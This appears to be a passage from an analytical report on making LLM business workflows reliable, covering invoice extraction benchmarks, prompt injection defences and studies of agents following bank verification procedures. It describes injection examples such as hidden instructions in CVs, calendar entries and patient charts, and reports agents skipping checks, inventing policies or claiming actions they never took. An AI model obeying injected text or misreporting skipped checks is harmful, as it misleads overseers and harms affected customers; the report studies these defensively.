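The method completed 384 of the 400 tasks, or 96%. All 16 failures occurred during compilation. In each case the code was valid and ran without errors but gave the wrong answer, so only the accuracy check kept the company from putting it into use.

XY also reports that every program that passed was completely reliable. But the company counts 16 failures among 400 compilations, so each task apparently had its own program, and a program that has already given the right answer will give it again for the same input. The experiment therefore doesn't show that one program can handle hundreds of differently worded requests. The savings at 1,000 transactions are a calculation that assumes people will reuse each program. XY gives no completion rate for direct calls on these tasks, so readers can't tell from the 96% whether compiling made the answers more accurate.

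The gains in speed and consistency are clearer. The compiled code typically took 4.5 milliseconds, compared with about two seconds for a direct call to the model. It always returned the same output for the same input, while direct calls did so 95% of the time, even at the model's least random setting.

### The same accuracy on invoices

Invoices are a harder test, because suppliers arrange them differently and the right values are hard to find with code alone. The second experiment used 5,680 documents from a public collection that *DocILE Benchmark for Document Information Localization and Extraction* (Šimsa, Šulc and colleagues, 2023) introduced for testing how well software reads business documents. XY's workflow used steps, prompts and schemas set in advance, and called a model for each extraction. If the output didn't fit the schema, the workflow tried again. XY also added a version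 that searched for the values with fixed text patterns instead of a model.

| Method | Key fields correct | Line items correct | Time per invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed text patterns, no model | 20.3% | 59.7% | 0.6 milliseconds |
| Compiled workflow with model calls | 80.0% | 80.4% | 2.7 seconds (median) |
| Direct model call | 80.0% | 74.5% | 6.3 seconds |
| LangChain | 80.0% | 75.6% | 6.2 seconds |
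| AutoGen | 77.8% | 78.9% | 13.7 seconds |

Key fields are single values such as the invoice number, date and total. Line items are the individual goods or services, with their quantities and prices. On key fields, the fixed workflow was no more accurate than a direct call, and both got one value in five wrong. Three methods got exactly the same score, most likely because they all used the same model and were limited by its ability to read the documents. The strict scoring, which required an exact match, may also have contributed.

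A predictable method can still be inaccurate. The text patterns were the most predictable method in the test because they always give the same result for the same invoice, but they found only 9.2% of currency amounts and 10.1% of customer names. The compiled workflow makes the order of the steps predictable, but the values from its model calls can still vary. XY did not measure how the accuracy of these calls changes over long periods of use.

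The line items are better evidence that a fixed workflow can help. The compiled workflow scored 5.9 percentage points above the direct call, too large a difference to be chance with so many documents. Narrower tasks may be easier for the model, as Anthropic suggests in its advice on chaining calls. But the workflow also had automatic retries and different prompts, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes. The retries also took time. About a tenth of the invoices were much slower than the rest, which raised the mean to 10.3 seconds, and the slowest took about three minutes.

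Both scores are little evidence of performance on medical documents. Šimsa and colleagues took just over half of their labelled documents from American television and radio stations, which have to publish their records of political advertising. The others came from an archive of documents from industries that affect public health, such as tobacco. All are in English and at most three pages long, and the annotators skipped documents with handwritten or redacted key information, so an insurer's files are likely to be messier.

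The 80.0% also cannot be compared with other published results on the same collection. The official score for key fields measures whether a system finds the right place on the page, whereas XY measured whether the text was right. XY used the training and validation documents because the answers for the 1,000 official test documents are secret. Anyone with access to the collection can see the answers XY used, so the model's training data may have included some of them.

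### Instructions hidden in a document

So far the errors have been accidental, but someone can also cause them deliberately. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker places an instruction in material that a model will read, and the model follows it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV telling the recruiter's AI to approve it for interview. He thinks developers may never be able to prevent such attacks completely.

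David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a field on a web page. Developers can stop SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it receives its instructions and the document as one sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next. Developers can train models to ignore instructions in documents, but *Twin Agent* (2026) notes that attackers who adapt to this training can still get through. David C therefore advises developers to assume that some attacks will succeed, and to use ordinary code to limit what the system can do.

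Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, turn this advice into a rule. Once a model has read untrusted material, that material must not be able to trigger a harmful action. They describe six designs that follow the rule to different degrees. In one, as in XY's workflow, a program decides on all the actions before a model reads any untrusted data. An injected instruction cannot add an action, but it can still change the content of a planned one. For example, if the plan is to email today's calendar to the user's boss, a malicious calendar entry can change what the email says but not who receives it.

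A stricter design limits what the model can return. In one example, an agent has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. If one model reads all the files and sends the email, instructions in a malicious file could make it send confidential documents to the attacker. The safer version uses a separate model call for each file, which can return only whether the file is an invoice. An attacker can then do no more than get a malicious file included in the email, and could get a file included anyway by submitting a real invoice.

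Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) extend this idea to more complex tasks in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*. A "quarantined" model reads the untrusted text, and a "privileged" model chooses the actions. The quarantined model can send the privileged model only whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list, because none of these can contain a new instruction. They built a shopping agent, a meeting scheduler and an agent that repairs software this way, and none of the attacks they tried succeeded.

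XY's GLP-1 schema meets the same condition, since it contains only numbers and yes-or-no values. The burst pipe claims example needs more care because its extraction module also returns the source passage for each value, and that passage could contain a hidden instruction. The orchestrator should show those passages to the handler and keep them out of the later modules' inputs.

These limits prevent an attacker from giving the system a new task, but they don't ensure that the values the model returns are true. Suppose someone hides instructions in a patient's chart to return a BMI of 36 and "yes" for failed step therapy. The model has no tools, so it cannot read another patient's records or change the coverage rule. But both values are valid, so the code approves the drug. Jacob and colleagues expressly exclude misleading inputs from the attacks their method is meant to stop.

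Their shopping agent has some protection against false values. The quarantined model scores each customer review from 0 to 10 for how strongly it supports the product, and the agent uses the median. One manipulated review among many has little effect on the median, but an insurer usually has only one chart for each patient. The insurer would have to check the chart against an independent source, such as pharmacy records that show whether the patient ever received the earlier treatment.

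*Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) suggests that removing a model's power to act protects a system more than restricting its output to a fixed format. The paper tested both measures on 649 attacks that had succeeded against a single undefended agent built on GPT-5 mini. When the agent passed information on in JSON, 14.18% of the attacks still succeeded. When a separate agent without access to the sensitive tools read the untrusted text, two attacks (0.31%) succeeded. With both measures, none succeeded. The attacks were chosen because they worked on the undefended agent, so attackers who knew about the defences might do better.

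Restrictions can also fail when the permitted tool is too powerful. *INFUSE* (2026) added two kinds of control to agents that work through a computer's command line, one of which allowed only the tool calls a task needed. Neither clearly reduced the number of successful attacks, though this result applies only to these adapted versions of the controls. This is probably because a single command-line tool can read, change or send almost anything, so restricting an agent to that tool limits it very little. A module that can only return four values is much easier to contain.

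### What the 135 security tests covered

XY tested its own defences on 135 cases. These seem to consist of 55 tests of the input gate, 40 of the output gate, and 40 of the code gate, half of them with vulnerable code and half with harmless workflows. The three gates performed very differently:

- The input gate looks for malicious instructions and personal data. It caught 95.8% of the prompt injections with no false alarms.
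- The code gate looks for weaknesses in the code that the model has written. It caught 15 of 20 vulnerable programs and wrongly flagged none of the 20 harmless workflows.
- The output gate looks for a secret marker that would show that the system's own instructions had leaked. It caught only 12.5% of the leaks. XY attributes this to the simulated test and doesn't consider it a measure of real performance.

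The injection test used only 30 inputs. Its results are consistent with 23 of 24 attacks being caught and six harmless inputs passing, although XY describes all 30 as adversarial. With so few attacks, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to 99%. XY-Corp publishes different figures with its code, giving a "success rate" of 100% for the code gate and 87.5% for the output gate without defining success.

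A bigger problem is that the input gate checks the user's request before the model writes the workflow, but hidden text in a patient's chart arrives later, while the workflow is running. These tests don't measure how often such text would change the extracted values.

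## Targeted analysis in the verification of business customers

Before a bank opens an account for a company, its staff check that the company exists, who controls it and whether anyone involved is on a sanctions list. Banks call this know-your-business verification. An AI agent that does this job reads the application, queries several sources and returns one of a few outcomes, such as approving the company or escalating the case to a specialist. An agent that skips most of the checks can still return the right outcome without having verified the customer, for example by approving an honest company without consulting the sanctions list.

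In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) measured how often agents give correct answers without doing the prescribed checks, and whether releasing a procedure one step at a time prevents this. Schabert works at Amazon Web Services, which sells access to the models in the experiment, and the test tasks also come from Amazon. Peters is at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich.

### Two ways to give an agent a procedure

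The usual method is to put the whole standard operating procedure in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before it starts a case. The model has access to every step at once, determines what to do next and can go back if it detects a mistake.

In the stepwise method, a server holds the procedure. The model requests a step, carries it out and reports the result in a structured form. The server releases the next step only after it receives the report. The reports make up the step record. The server communicates with the model through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools and data.

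Stepwise delivery gives the agent less freedom than a full prompt, but more than the modules in the insurance examples have. One model handles the whole case in a single session. The server controls the order and pace of the steps, but it moves on when the model reports that a step is complete, so the model could still report a check it never ran.

The tasks come from *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from procedures in fields such as healthcare, logistics and finance. Human experts wrote the procedures. A Claude model then refined the text and generated the tools and test cases, which the experts checked. The tools are mock-ups that return values prepared in advance, so an agent never has to deal with a register that is offline or has changed its format.

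Schabert and Peters ran 15,475 trials on 13 of the benchmark's procedures in July and August 2026. They used four open-weight models, which anyone can download: the small Ministral 3 8B, the larger DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 5, and Kimi K2.5, which they class as a frontier model. Each model attempted each task once with the whole procedure and once step by step. The main results cover 12 procedures because the video annotation procedure has too many branches for their measure of adherence.

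Both methods used the same rewritten text. Schabert and Peters marked each instruction with words such as "MUST" and "MAY", named the exact tool for each step, and spelled out thresholds and exceptions. In separate runs with DeepSeek, this rewriting affected accuracy far more than the delivery method. The model got 61% of tasks right with the original procedures and 83% with the rewritten ones. When the server released the rewritten steps one at a time, it got 78% right. A firm with vague procedures would probably gain more from editing them than from installing a server to deliver them.

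As a side effect, the clearer text raised the share of DeepSeek's correct answers that came without enough of the prescribed tool calls, from 0.3% to 5.1%. Schabert and Peters think the precise rules let the model infer answers without calling the tools.

### Correct answers without the checks

The business-verification procedure has eight tools. Each model attempted 90 cases with each method:

| Model | Correct, whole procedure | Of these, without adherence | Correct, one step at a time | Of these, without adherence |
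|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 50 | 22 (44%) | 39 | 3 (8%) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 73 | 36 (49%) | 35 | 0 |
| GLM 5 | 65 | 20 (31%) | 50 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 71 | 34 (48%) | 54 | 0 |

When the prompt contained the whole procedure, between 31% and 49% of each model's correct answers came from runs that did not adhere to the prescribed checks. Delivering the procedure step by step reduced this to between 0% and 8%. A run counted as non-adherent if the agent called fewer than half of the expected tools, so an agent that called three of eight would be included. This definition does not support the claim in the paper's introduction that these agents ran none of the verification tools.

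The table also shows a large drop in accuracy across the four models, from 72% (259 of 360 answers) with the whole procedure to 49% (178) with stepwise delivery. DeepSeek's correct answers fell by more than half. Correct answers with adherence rose only from 147 to 175, so most of the unsupported correct answers were lost without supported ones replacing them.

The benchmark's answer key may explain part of this. In the original procedure, the agent must return "awaiting information" at the first step if the company's profile looks irregular, but must escalate at a later step if any check raises a concern. All 34 cases with "awaiting information" as the correct answer involve a suspected shell company, one with no real business of its own. An agent that stops at the first step can get these cases right with few tool calls, while one that runs every check finds a reason to escalate and is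 marked wrong.

Some of the apparent shortcuts may therefore be early exits that the procedure seems to allow. Schabert and Peters do not break the results down by outcome, so the size of this effect is unknown. The experiment is good evidence that a correct answer can hide missing checks, but the 31–49% figure is a poor estimate of how often a bank's agent would skip them.

### Raw and grounded success

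To separate supported answers from unsupported ones, Schabert and Peters first calculate how many of the expected tools the agent called. If $N$ is the set of tools a case calls for and $C$ is the set the agent called, then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|C \cap N|}{|N|}$$

A run is adherent if its coverage is at least 0.5. Raw success is the share of all runs that give a correct answer. Grounded success is the share of all runs that are correct and adherent.

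Suppose an agent verifies 100 companies with each method, with these invented results:

| | Correct, adherent | Correct, not adherent | Wrong, adherent | Wrong, not adherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole procedure | 64 | 16 | 14 | 6 |
| One step at a time | 74 | 1 | 23 | 2 |

With stepwise delivery, raw success falls from $64 + 16 = 80\%$ to $74 + 1 = 75\%$, while grounded success rises from 64% to 74%. A manager who looks only at raw success would conclude that the agent got worse, but looking only at grounded success would hide the five additional wrong decisions.

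A firm needs to know both how many customers get the right decision (raw success) and how many get the right decision supported by at least some of the required work (grounded success).

### Results across twelve procedures

The models differed much more in accuracy than in adherence once the server controlled the steps. In this table, each pair of figures gives the result with the whole procedure and then with stepwise delivery:

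| Model | Adherence | Grounded success | Change in raw success | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% → 95% | 61.0% → 67.5% | +2.3 points (not significant) | 0.4 → 1.0 cents |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% → 97% | 78.6% → 79.0% | −2.5 points | 2.3 → 5.8 cents |
| GLM 5 | 92% → 99% | 84.8% → 82.0% | −4.7 points | 2.1 → 4.5 cents |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% → 99% | 85.5% → 83.8% | −3.8 points | 2.1 → 4.4 cents |

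Adherence rose for every model, and correct answers without adherence fell from 2.1–4.5% of all runs to 0.2–0.3%. Such answers were fairly rare across the 12 procedures overall, so business verification was an extreme case.

Ministral's grounded success rose by 6.5 points, a clear improvement, but its raw success rose by only 2.3 points, which could be chance. About two-thirds of the grounded gain came from correct answers shifting from non-adherent to adherent runs. An auditor would value that shift, but customers would get about as many correct decisions as before.

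Raw accuracy fell by 2.5 to 4.7 points for all three larger models, and none had a significant gain in grounded success. GLM 5's grounded success fell by 2.9 points when every run counts equally, a statistically significant loss. When every procedure counts equally instead, it rose by 0.8 points, so the direction of the change depends on the mix of work.

When Kimi received the procedure step by step instead of all at once, the share of its runs that were adherent but wrong rose from 9.0% to 14.9%. In 1,000 cases, a reviewer would see about 149 wrong answers accompanied by a record of at least half the expected checks, compared with 90 before. A reviewer who takes a well-filled record as a sign of a correct answer could therefore let more mistakes through.

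Schabert and Peters attribute the lower accuracy among adherent runs to a change in which cases belong to that group. Stepwise delivery makes models work through hard cases they used to abandon or shortcut, and they still get many of these wrong. This probably explains some of the decline, but it cannot explain the fall in raw success, because moving cases between groups does not change the total number of correct answers.

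Schabert and Peters also measured the agents' predictability as the share of adherent runs that used the most common sequence of tools. With stepwise delivery, this share rose by about 14 points for DeepSeek and 7 for GLM 5, but the smaller gains for Kimi and Ministral could be due to chance. On the procedure for classifying dangerous goods, GLM 5 went from six different sequences to one. Ministral used more distinct sequences with stepwise delivery than without it, even though it skipped fewer checks. Giving a small model its instructions in a controlled order evidently doesn't ensure that it carries them out the same way each time.

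Stepwise delivery cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much and took 2.2 to 2.8 times as long, mainly because the system resent the accumulated conversation to the model at every step. Prompt caching, which lets a provider reuse text it has already processed, would reduce the extra cost.

For most banks, the extra two or three cents per case would matter much less than the extra errors. The small model's low price is also a weak reason to use it. Ministral with stepwise delivery costs about one cent less per case than Kimi with the whole procedure, which saves around $110 on 10,000 cases. But its grounded success is 18 percentage points lower, so the bank would get about 1,800 fewer correct answers with adequate coverage.

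### Procedures that require looking ahead

The averages combine large gains on some procedures with large losses on others. Stepwise delivery helped most where agents had been skipping the prescribed tools. Averaged over the four models, grounded success rose by 39.8 points on a procedure for detecting spoofed traffic and by 13.3 points on patient intake, where GLM 5 improved from 48% to 100%.

The largest losses were 21.6 points on classifying videos and 14.0 points on the harder of two procedures for detecting abuse of referral programmes. According to Nandi and colleagues, the agent in the harder procedure considers patterns over time and earlier violations, then chooses among seven enforcement actions. The easier procedure has only three outcomes, and its loss was 6.4 points.

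Schabert and Peters attribute these losses to the agent's inability to look ahead. For example, step 4 of a procedure might require an agent to suspend any account with a high risk score, while step 6 makes an exception for a first violation. An agent with the whole text can apply the exception before it decides, but one that sees a single step at a time records a suspension at step 4 and may not revise it at step 6. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it separately.

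A person could rewrite the procedure so that the exception comes first, or the orchestrator could choose the branch. In Schabert and Peters's system, the server does not use tool results to select the next step, and they leave this to future work. But in the FAOPs scheme, code tests a stored value to decide what runs next, so Schabert and Peters's results may not apply to workflows of that kind.

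Balaji, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond IVR*, tested such a design on simulated customer-support conversations, including loan applications. They work at Observe.AI, a vendor that uses the design in its own product. One agent received the whole procedure and all its tools. The other received one task at a time, and an orchestrator used the tool results to select the next task and its tools. Any missing, extra or misordered tool call reduced the score for the conversation to zero.

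GPT-4o's average score rose from 0.564 with the whole procedure to 0.717 with one task at a time. When customers supplied all the necessary information and every tool worked, the two methods performed almost equally, at 0.871 and 0.873. The difference came from conversations in which a tool failed (0.511 to 0.857) or the customer left out information (0.309 to 0.530).

These results suggest that controlling the order need not reduce accuracy on branching procedures if the orchestrator also handles the branches. They also suggest that Schabert and Peters's mock tools may hide one of the main benefits of such control, since in a real bank a company register will sometimes fail to respond. In Balaji and colleagues' test, the correct response to a failed tool was to avoid the later calls that depended on it, but agents with the whole procedure often made those calls anyway. Part of the gain follows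 from the design, because the orchestrator doesn't offer the later tools until the current task is complete.

### What the measure of adherence leaves out

Calling half of the expected tools is a low standard for compliance work. A bank that has checked a company's tax number and licence still has to screen it for sanctions. Schabert and Peters chose this threshold because some procedures have branches on which an agent can correctly finish early.

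They report that stepwise delivery improves every model's adherence when a run has to include some minimum share of the expected tools, for any minimum from 0.3 to 0.7. But when a run has to include every expected tool, stepwise delivery lowers adherence for two of the four models. GLM 5's falls from 87% with the whole procedure to 84% with stepwise delivery, and Kimi's falls from 89% to 83%.

The stricter test also penalises an agent that correctly leaves out a tool. A fair test would need a list of the tools each case requires, which SOP-Bench doesn't provide. Schabert and Peters tried to reconstruct the lists from correct runs. Lists based on runs with the whole procedure made stepwise delivery look worse, while lists based on stepwise runs made the whole procedure look worse by a similar amount. A neutral method was available for only two of the 12 procedures. They conclude that unsupported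 answers fell for Ministral under every definition they tried, but that the result for the larger models depends on the definition.

For two procedures, customer service and video classification, the main analysis infers the expected tools from correct runs with the whole procedure. Without these two, the results for stepwise delivery look better, with a grounded gain of 8.8 points for Ministral and 5.0 for DeepSeek. However, stepwise delivery did worst on video classification, so the improvement from excluding it doesn't show that faulty measurement caused the losses.

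The measure is also based only on the names of the tools. It does not account for their order, the information the agent sent to them or whether the agent used the results. An agent that searched the sanctions list for the wrong company would still get credit for the search.

A bank can set a better standard for its own cases, because its compliance staff know which checks are mandatory. A gate in code could block any approval unless the record contains a result from each mandatory tool for the company being verified. Such a gate works with either delivery method. It would catch an agent that skipped the sanctions check, but not one that misread a match.

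### When the procedure itself is wrong

An agent that follows instructions more faithfully is also more likely to reproduce their errors. In pilot runs on customer-service tasks, accuracy was 14 points lower when the model received the procedure one step at a time than when it received the whole procedure at once. The step records showed that the fault was in steps 9 and 10, which decide whether a case is resolved or needs escalation. The conditions for escalation came first, so the model escalated cases before considering whether they were already resolved.

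Schabert and Peters gave the records of the failed runs to another agent, whose job was to improve procedures. Within 60 seconds it moved the test for resolved cases to the front, and the gap shrank to 4 points. The remaining gap came from another problem in step 9.

The repair shows why a step record is useful. Without it, staff would have seen only a wrong final answer and had to read many conversations to find the faulty step. But the faulty order had done much less harm to agents that could see the whole procedure. A bank that controls an agent step by step needs to test its procedures more carefully, because the agent is less able to compensate for a badly written one.

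A procedure for inspecting warehouse packages had a different fault, in that its mock barcode checker judged matches by testing whether the order number was even. Its result contradicted the answer key in 62 of 150 cases (41%). With stepwise delivery, DeepSeek used the tool as instructed and got 45% of the tasks right. With the whole procedure, it got 57% right because it ignored the tool and read the barcode result directly from the input data.

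Schabert and Peters exclude this procedure from the main results and use it to argue that higher accuracy can be misleading. It also illustrates how freedom can help, since the agent that bypassed a broken tool made fewer mistakes. But a warehouse that looked only at final answers might never have learned that the tool was broken.

The corrections complicate the comparison between the two methods. Schabert and Peters used step records to find and fix faults in four procedures, but did not similarly review the runs with the whole procedure. They also found the faults on the same tasks they later used for the evaluation. Both choices probably favour stepwise delivery, which makes the larger models' loss of accuracy harder to dismiss.

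### The argument from stronger models

These results support the objection that stronger models don't need narrow limits. With the whole procedure in the prompt, adherence rose from 76% for the smallest model to 95% for Kimi, which left Kimi little room to improve. Kimi's raw accuracy fell and its costs doubled when it received the steps one at a time. If this trend continues, a stronger model will follow almost any procedure unaided, and stepwise delivery will only make it slower and less accurate. Anthropic's view that models can handle more autonomy than people give them also supports this objection.

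The trend is less clear in business verification. Kimi got 48% of its correct answers without adherence, compared with 44% for the much smaller Ministral. The doubtful answer key may explain some of this. Still, the comparison gives no reason to expect a more capable model to run more of the checks when it can reach an answer without them.

The objection is really about the best models available, and Schabert and Peters tested none of the leading closed models, which companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer only through their own services or partners. Other work from 2026 covers parts of the question:

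- Balaji and colleagues compared the two designs on closed models, but the strongest was GPT-4o, which dates from 2024.
- Nandi and colleagues tested closed Claude models up to Claude Opus 4.5, but only with the whole procedure. The best result on business verification was 58%.
- Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, tested GPT-5 and two other models as customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. They also had no stepwise condition.

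None of these studies shows how stepwise control affects the accuracy of a current leading model, but they do show that procedural mistakes continued in newer and larger models. Cao and colleagues at the travel-technology company Amadeus found that between 27% and 78% of the benchmark's reported successes hid a violation, such as an agent inventing a policy or claiming to have done something it hadn't. No model completed more than 24% of tasks successfully and without a violation in all four attempts.

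Besides skipped checks, these violations include ignoring a customer's wishes and leaving a question unanswered. GPT-5 judged the transcripts, including its own, although the researchers reviewed 131 cases by hand. *SOP-Maze* (Wang, 2025), an earlier benchmark, found that nearly all leading models of the time struggled with complicated business procedures, and lists difficulty following the procedure as one of three main types of error.

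Newer models did not always do better on SOP-Bench either. Claude Opus 4 got 72.4% of tasks right, Opus 4.1 69.4% and Opus 4.5 68.3%, all with an agent design that alternates between reasoning and tool calls. The differences are small, and errors in the answer key could affect them. They are a reason to test a new model before putting it into a workflow, but weak evidence that progress has stopped, especially since all three are now old.

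One of Nandi and colleagues' smaller experiments suggests that a shorter tool list can improve a capable model's accuracy, even if the model doesn't need help with the order of the steps. On the video-annotation procedure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had access to 26 tools but needed only six. It got 20.8% of tasks right with all 26, and 37% when the researchers removed the 20 it didn't need.

A more capable model also can't learn a particular firm's rules from its general training. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a customer who asks for a refund. Paying it immediately would be reasonable, but the firm's policy is to verify the entitlement, open a ticket, offer a 30-day extension and then offer a 50% credit. This is a good reason to give the agent the written procedure. A strong model might then follow it without enforcement, but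 the paper notes that compliance still depends on the model unless software enforces the sequence.

Schabert and Peters's main reply to the objection is that the record has value even when accuracy does not rise. A bank may have to show, years later, that it screened a particular company on a particular date. It could not prove this by showing that its model runs the screening in 99% of cases.

This reply is a strong argument for keeping records but a weaker one for stepwise delivery. Schabert and Peters calculated adherence for both methods from automatic tool-call logs, so an agent given the whole procedure at once also leaves evidence of which checks it ran. Stepwise delivery adds a stated result for each step, which makes errors easier to locate, but Schabert and Peters acknowledge that a developer could make an agent given the whole procedure produce similar checkpoints.

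If every company needs the same checks, a bank can avoid most of the problem with a simpler design, which Schabert and Peters did not test. The orchestrator could run all the mandatory searches in code, store the results and then have a model interpret them. The model could still misjudge a possible sanctions match, but it could not skip the search. It would also have all the results before it had to reach a conclusion. Stepwise control is more useful when the next check depends on a judgement about the last one, for example when an unusual ownership structure requires a search for the people behind it.

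## Which part of the constraint makes agents follow the procedure

Constraints on an agent usually combine clearer instructions, less information at a time, and an order of steps that code enforces. In Schabert and Peters's tests, for example, the stepwise agents saw less text and also no longer controlled the order of steps. If an agent then follows the procedure better, any of these changes could be the cause. The cause matters because rewriting instructions costs a firm much less than turning a procedure into software and maintaining it.

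### Removing one part at a time

*ATLAS* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes a travel planner in which separate agents search for information, list the rules a trip has to satisfy, draft a plan and check it. In an ablation, the researchers removed the agent that lists the rules, left the rest unchanged and repeated the measurement. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the whole system solved 44.4% of 180 tasks, and the system without that agent solved 30.0%. Listing the rules therefore raised the success rate by about 14 percentage points.

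Removing one component at a time in an ablation can give misleading results when two components do the same job. Suppose a rule against visiting a restaurant twice appears both in the prompt and in a code check. If either one prevents most repeats, removing the other barely changes the score, and both look useless. Researchers also have to test the agent with both removed. A complete test of clearer instructions, less information and enforced order needs $2^3 = 8$ versions of the agent, one for each combination. Nobody has yet published such a test for the systems described here.

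### A program that calls the model

In *Blueprint First, Model Second*, Qiu, Ye and colleagues (2025), who work at Alibaba, test their own system, the Source Code Agent, which depends heavily on enforcement. Experts write the procedure as an ordinary program, called an execution blueprint. The program contains every branch, so the model never chooses the path. It calls a model only at marked points, for jobs such as interpreting an error log. Each call has its own narrow prompt, and code can check the answer's format before the next step uses it.

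The main test was TravelPlanner (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built from 1,225 travel requests and a fixed database of flights, hotels, restaurants and attractions. A plan passes only if it satisfies every hard constraint in the request, such as a budget or a type of room, and all eight commonsense rules, such as not repeating a restaurant. Agents have to apply the commonsense rules without being told them.

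One request asks for a trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach from 13 to 15 March 2022, for at most $1,400. With the rules that Qiu and colleagues publish, the Source Code Agent would handle it roughly like this:

1. The program searches for flights, hotels, restaurants and attractions.
2. It removes every hotel that requires a stay of more than two nights, and the model chooses from the rest.
3. For each meal, it removes the restaurants already in the plan and asks the model to choose another. If the model picks La Pino'z Pizza for lunch on the second day, that restaurant is no longer on the list for dinner.
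4. It compares the final city with Washington and raises an error if they differ.

The model still makes choices, but only among restaurants that remain on the list. The budget is less protected. Qiu and colleagues attribute the agent's weak results on hard constraints to a lack of code that checks them, so a plan could follow all four steps and still cost $1,500.

### Checking the reported gains

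Qiu and colleagues compare their agent with several others, including ATLAS and ReAct. In ReAct, a model reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats. All the scores below are for Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model.

| Agent | Tasks | All commonsense rules met | All hard constraints met | Passed | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 1,000 test tasks | 16.5% | 39.1% | 10.4% | 14.0 |
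| ATLAS | 1,000 test tasks | 31.0% | 42.0% | 18.0% | Not given |
| ATLAS | 180 validation tasks | 37.8% | 38.9% | 23.3% | Not given |
| ATLAS with two rules added in words | 180 validation tasks | 48.3% | 47.2% | 33.3% | Not given |
| Source Code Agent | Reported as the 1,000 test tasks | 54.4% | 38.9% | 35.6% | 10.2 |

The pass rates reported for the Source Code Agent and ATLAS, the first almost double the second, probably come from different sets of tasks. Qiu and colleagues describe their results as averages of three runs on the 1,000 test tasks, but no such average rounds to 35.56%, 54.44% or 38.89%. These figures match 64, 98 and 70 passes out of 180, the number of validation tasks. The scores for the other agents match those in the ATLAS paper to the last digit, so Qiu and colleagues probably copied them. ATLAS passed 23.3% of the validation tasks, which would reduce the Source Code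 Agent's lead from 17.6 points to 12.2.

The reported 96.0% fall in constraint violations, from 275 for ATLAS to 11 for the Source Code Agent, covers only the commonsense rules. Violations of hard constraints rose from 265 to 336. The figure of 11 is also inconsistent with the pass rates, which show that about 46% of the agent's plans broke at least one commonsense rule. That means at least 82 violations in 180 plans, or 456 in 1,000. The share of failed commonsense checks is a better measure. It fell by about 56%, from 16.6% for ATLAS on the validation tasks to 7.3% for the Source Code Agent.

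The reduction from ReAct's 14.0 steps to 10.2 is 27.1%, but part of it comes from combining several tool calls into one, which doesn't necessarily reduce the work. The reduction also didn't carry over to ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, where the Source Code Agent averaged 16.8 steps and ReAct 14.0. The Source Code Agent completed more of those tasks, 97.0% compared with 91.0%. The paper reports the same averages on both benchmarks for ReAct (14.0 steps) and for ReAct with an added reflection stage (16.1). That would be a surprising coincidence for such different tasks, so the pair for one benchmark may be a copying error.

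The Source Code Agent's lead over ATLAS also depends on the model. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the Source Code Agent passed 40.0% of tasks, while ATLAS passed 35.0% on the test set and 44.4% on the validation set. If the 40.0% is a validation score, ATLAS did better.

### Enforcement or better instructions?

The main comparison gives the Source Code Agent an advantage because its programmers had put the benchmark's unwritten rules into the code. To correct for this, Qiu and colleagues added the eight commonsense rules and five hard constraints to the prompts of ReAct, ATLAS and CodeAct, an agent that acts by writing Python. On 100 tasks, ReAct scored 17.0, CodeAct 19.0, ATLAS 24.5 and the Source Code Agent 37.2. Qiu and colleagues attribute the remaining 12.7-point lead over ATLAS to enforcement, because a model can break a rule even when its prompt states it.

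That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate enforcement. Every agent gets the same rules, but the Source Code Agent also has narrower prompts, combined tools and a fixed order. Any of these could account for some of the 12.7 points. Researchers could isolate the effect of enforcement by replacing only the blueprint's code checks with the same rules in words.

It is also unclear what the experiment's scores measure. They are supposed to be the average share of constraints that each plan satisfied. By that measure, the main results imply scores of about 71 for the Source Code Agent and 64 for ATLAS without any added rules, but the reported scores are far lower. The paper also tested significance with McNemar's test, which is for yes-or-no results, not averages.

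Choi and colleagues provide evidence that clearer instructions can produce much of the gain. They told ATLAS about two of the unwritten rules: don't repeat a restaurant, and don't combine flights with driving your own car. With Claude Sonnet 4, the pass rate rose from 23.3% to 33.3% (60 of 180 tasks). The Source Code Agent apparently passed 64, so the two instructions closed most of the gap.

Instructions worked much better at preventing repeated restaurants than transport conflicts. In the counts Qiu and colleagues cite, repeated restaurants fell from 20 to 2, but transport conflicts fell only from 65 to 38. A check in code could still prevent many transport conflicts.

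The results on hard constraints are evidence that the fixed order and narrow prompts alone do not make agents follow the procedure. Every agent could read these constraints in the request, and the Source Code Agent met all of them in 38.9% of its plans, the same share as ATLAS on the validation tasks. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the Source Code Agent had no code to check them. If so, its other restrictions did not make up for that. But their account is inconsistent, because they also write, when describing the ablation, that the blueprint encodes the hard constraints too.

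Alibaba's own operations offer a more direct test of enforcement. One blueprint diagnoses servers that run out of memory. Copying a server's memory to a file briefly freezes the server, so the program blocks this step until the server has stopped handling customers' requests. Before Alibaba added this guard, about six incidents per quarter involved a server that was still in use, and afterwards there were none. Qiu and colleagues do not specify how many of the earlier incidents were caused by agents rather than engineers.

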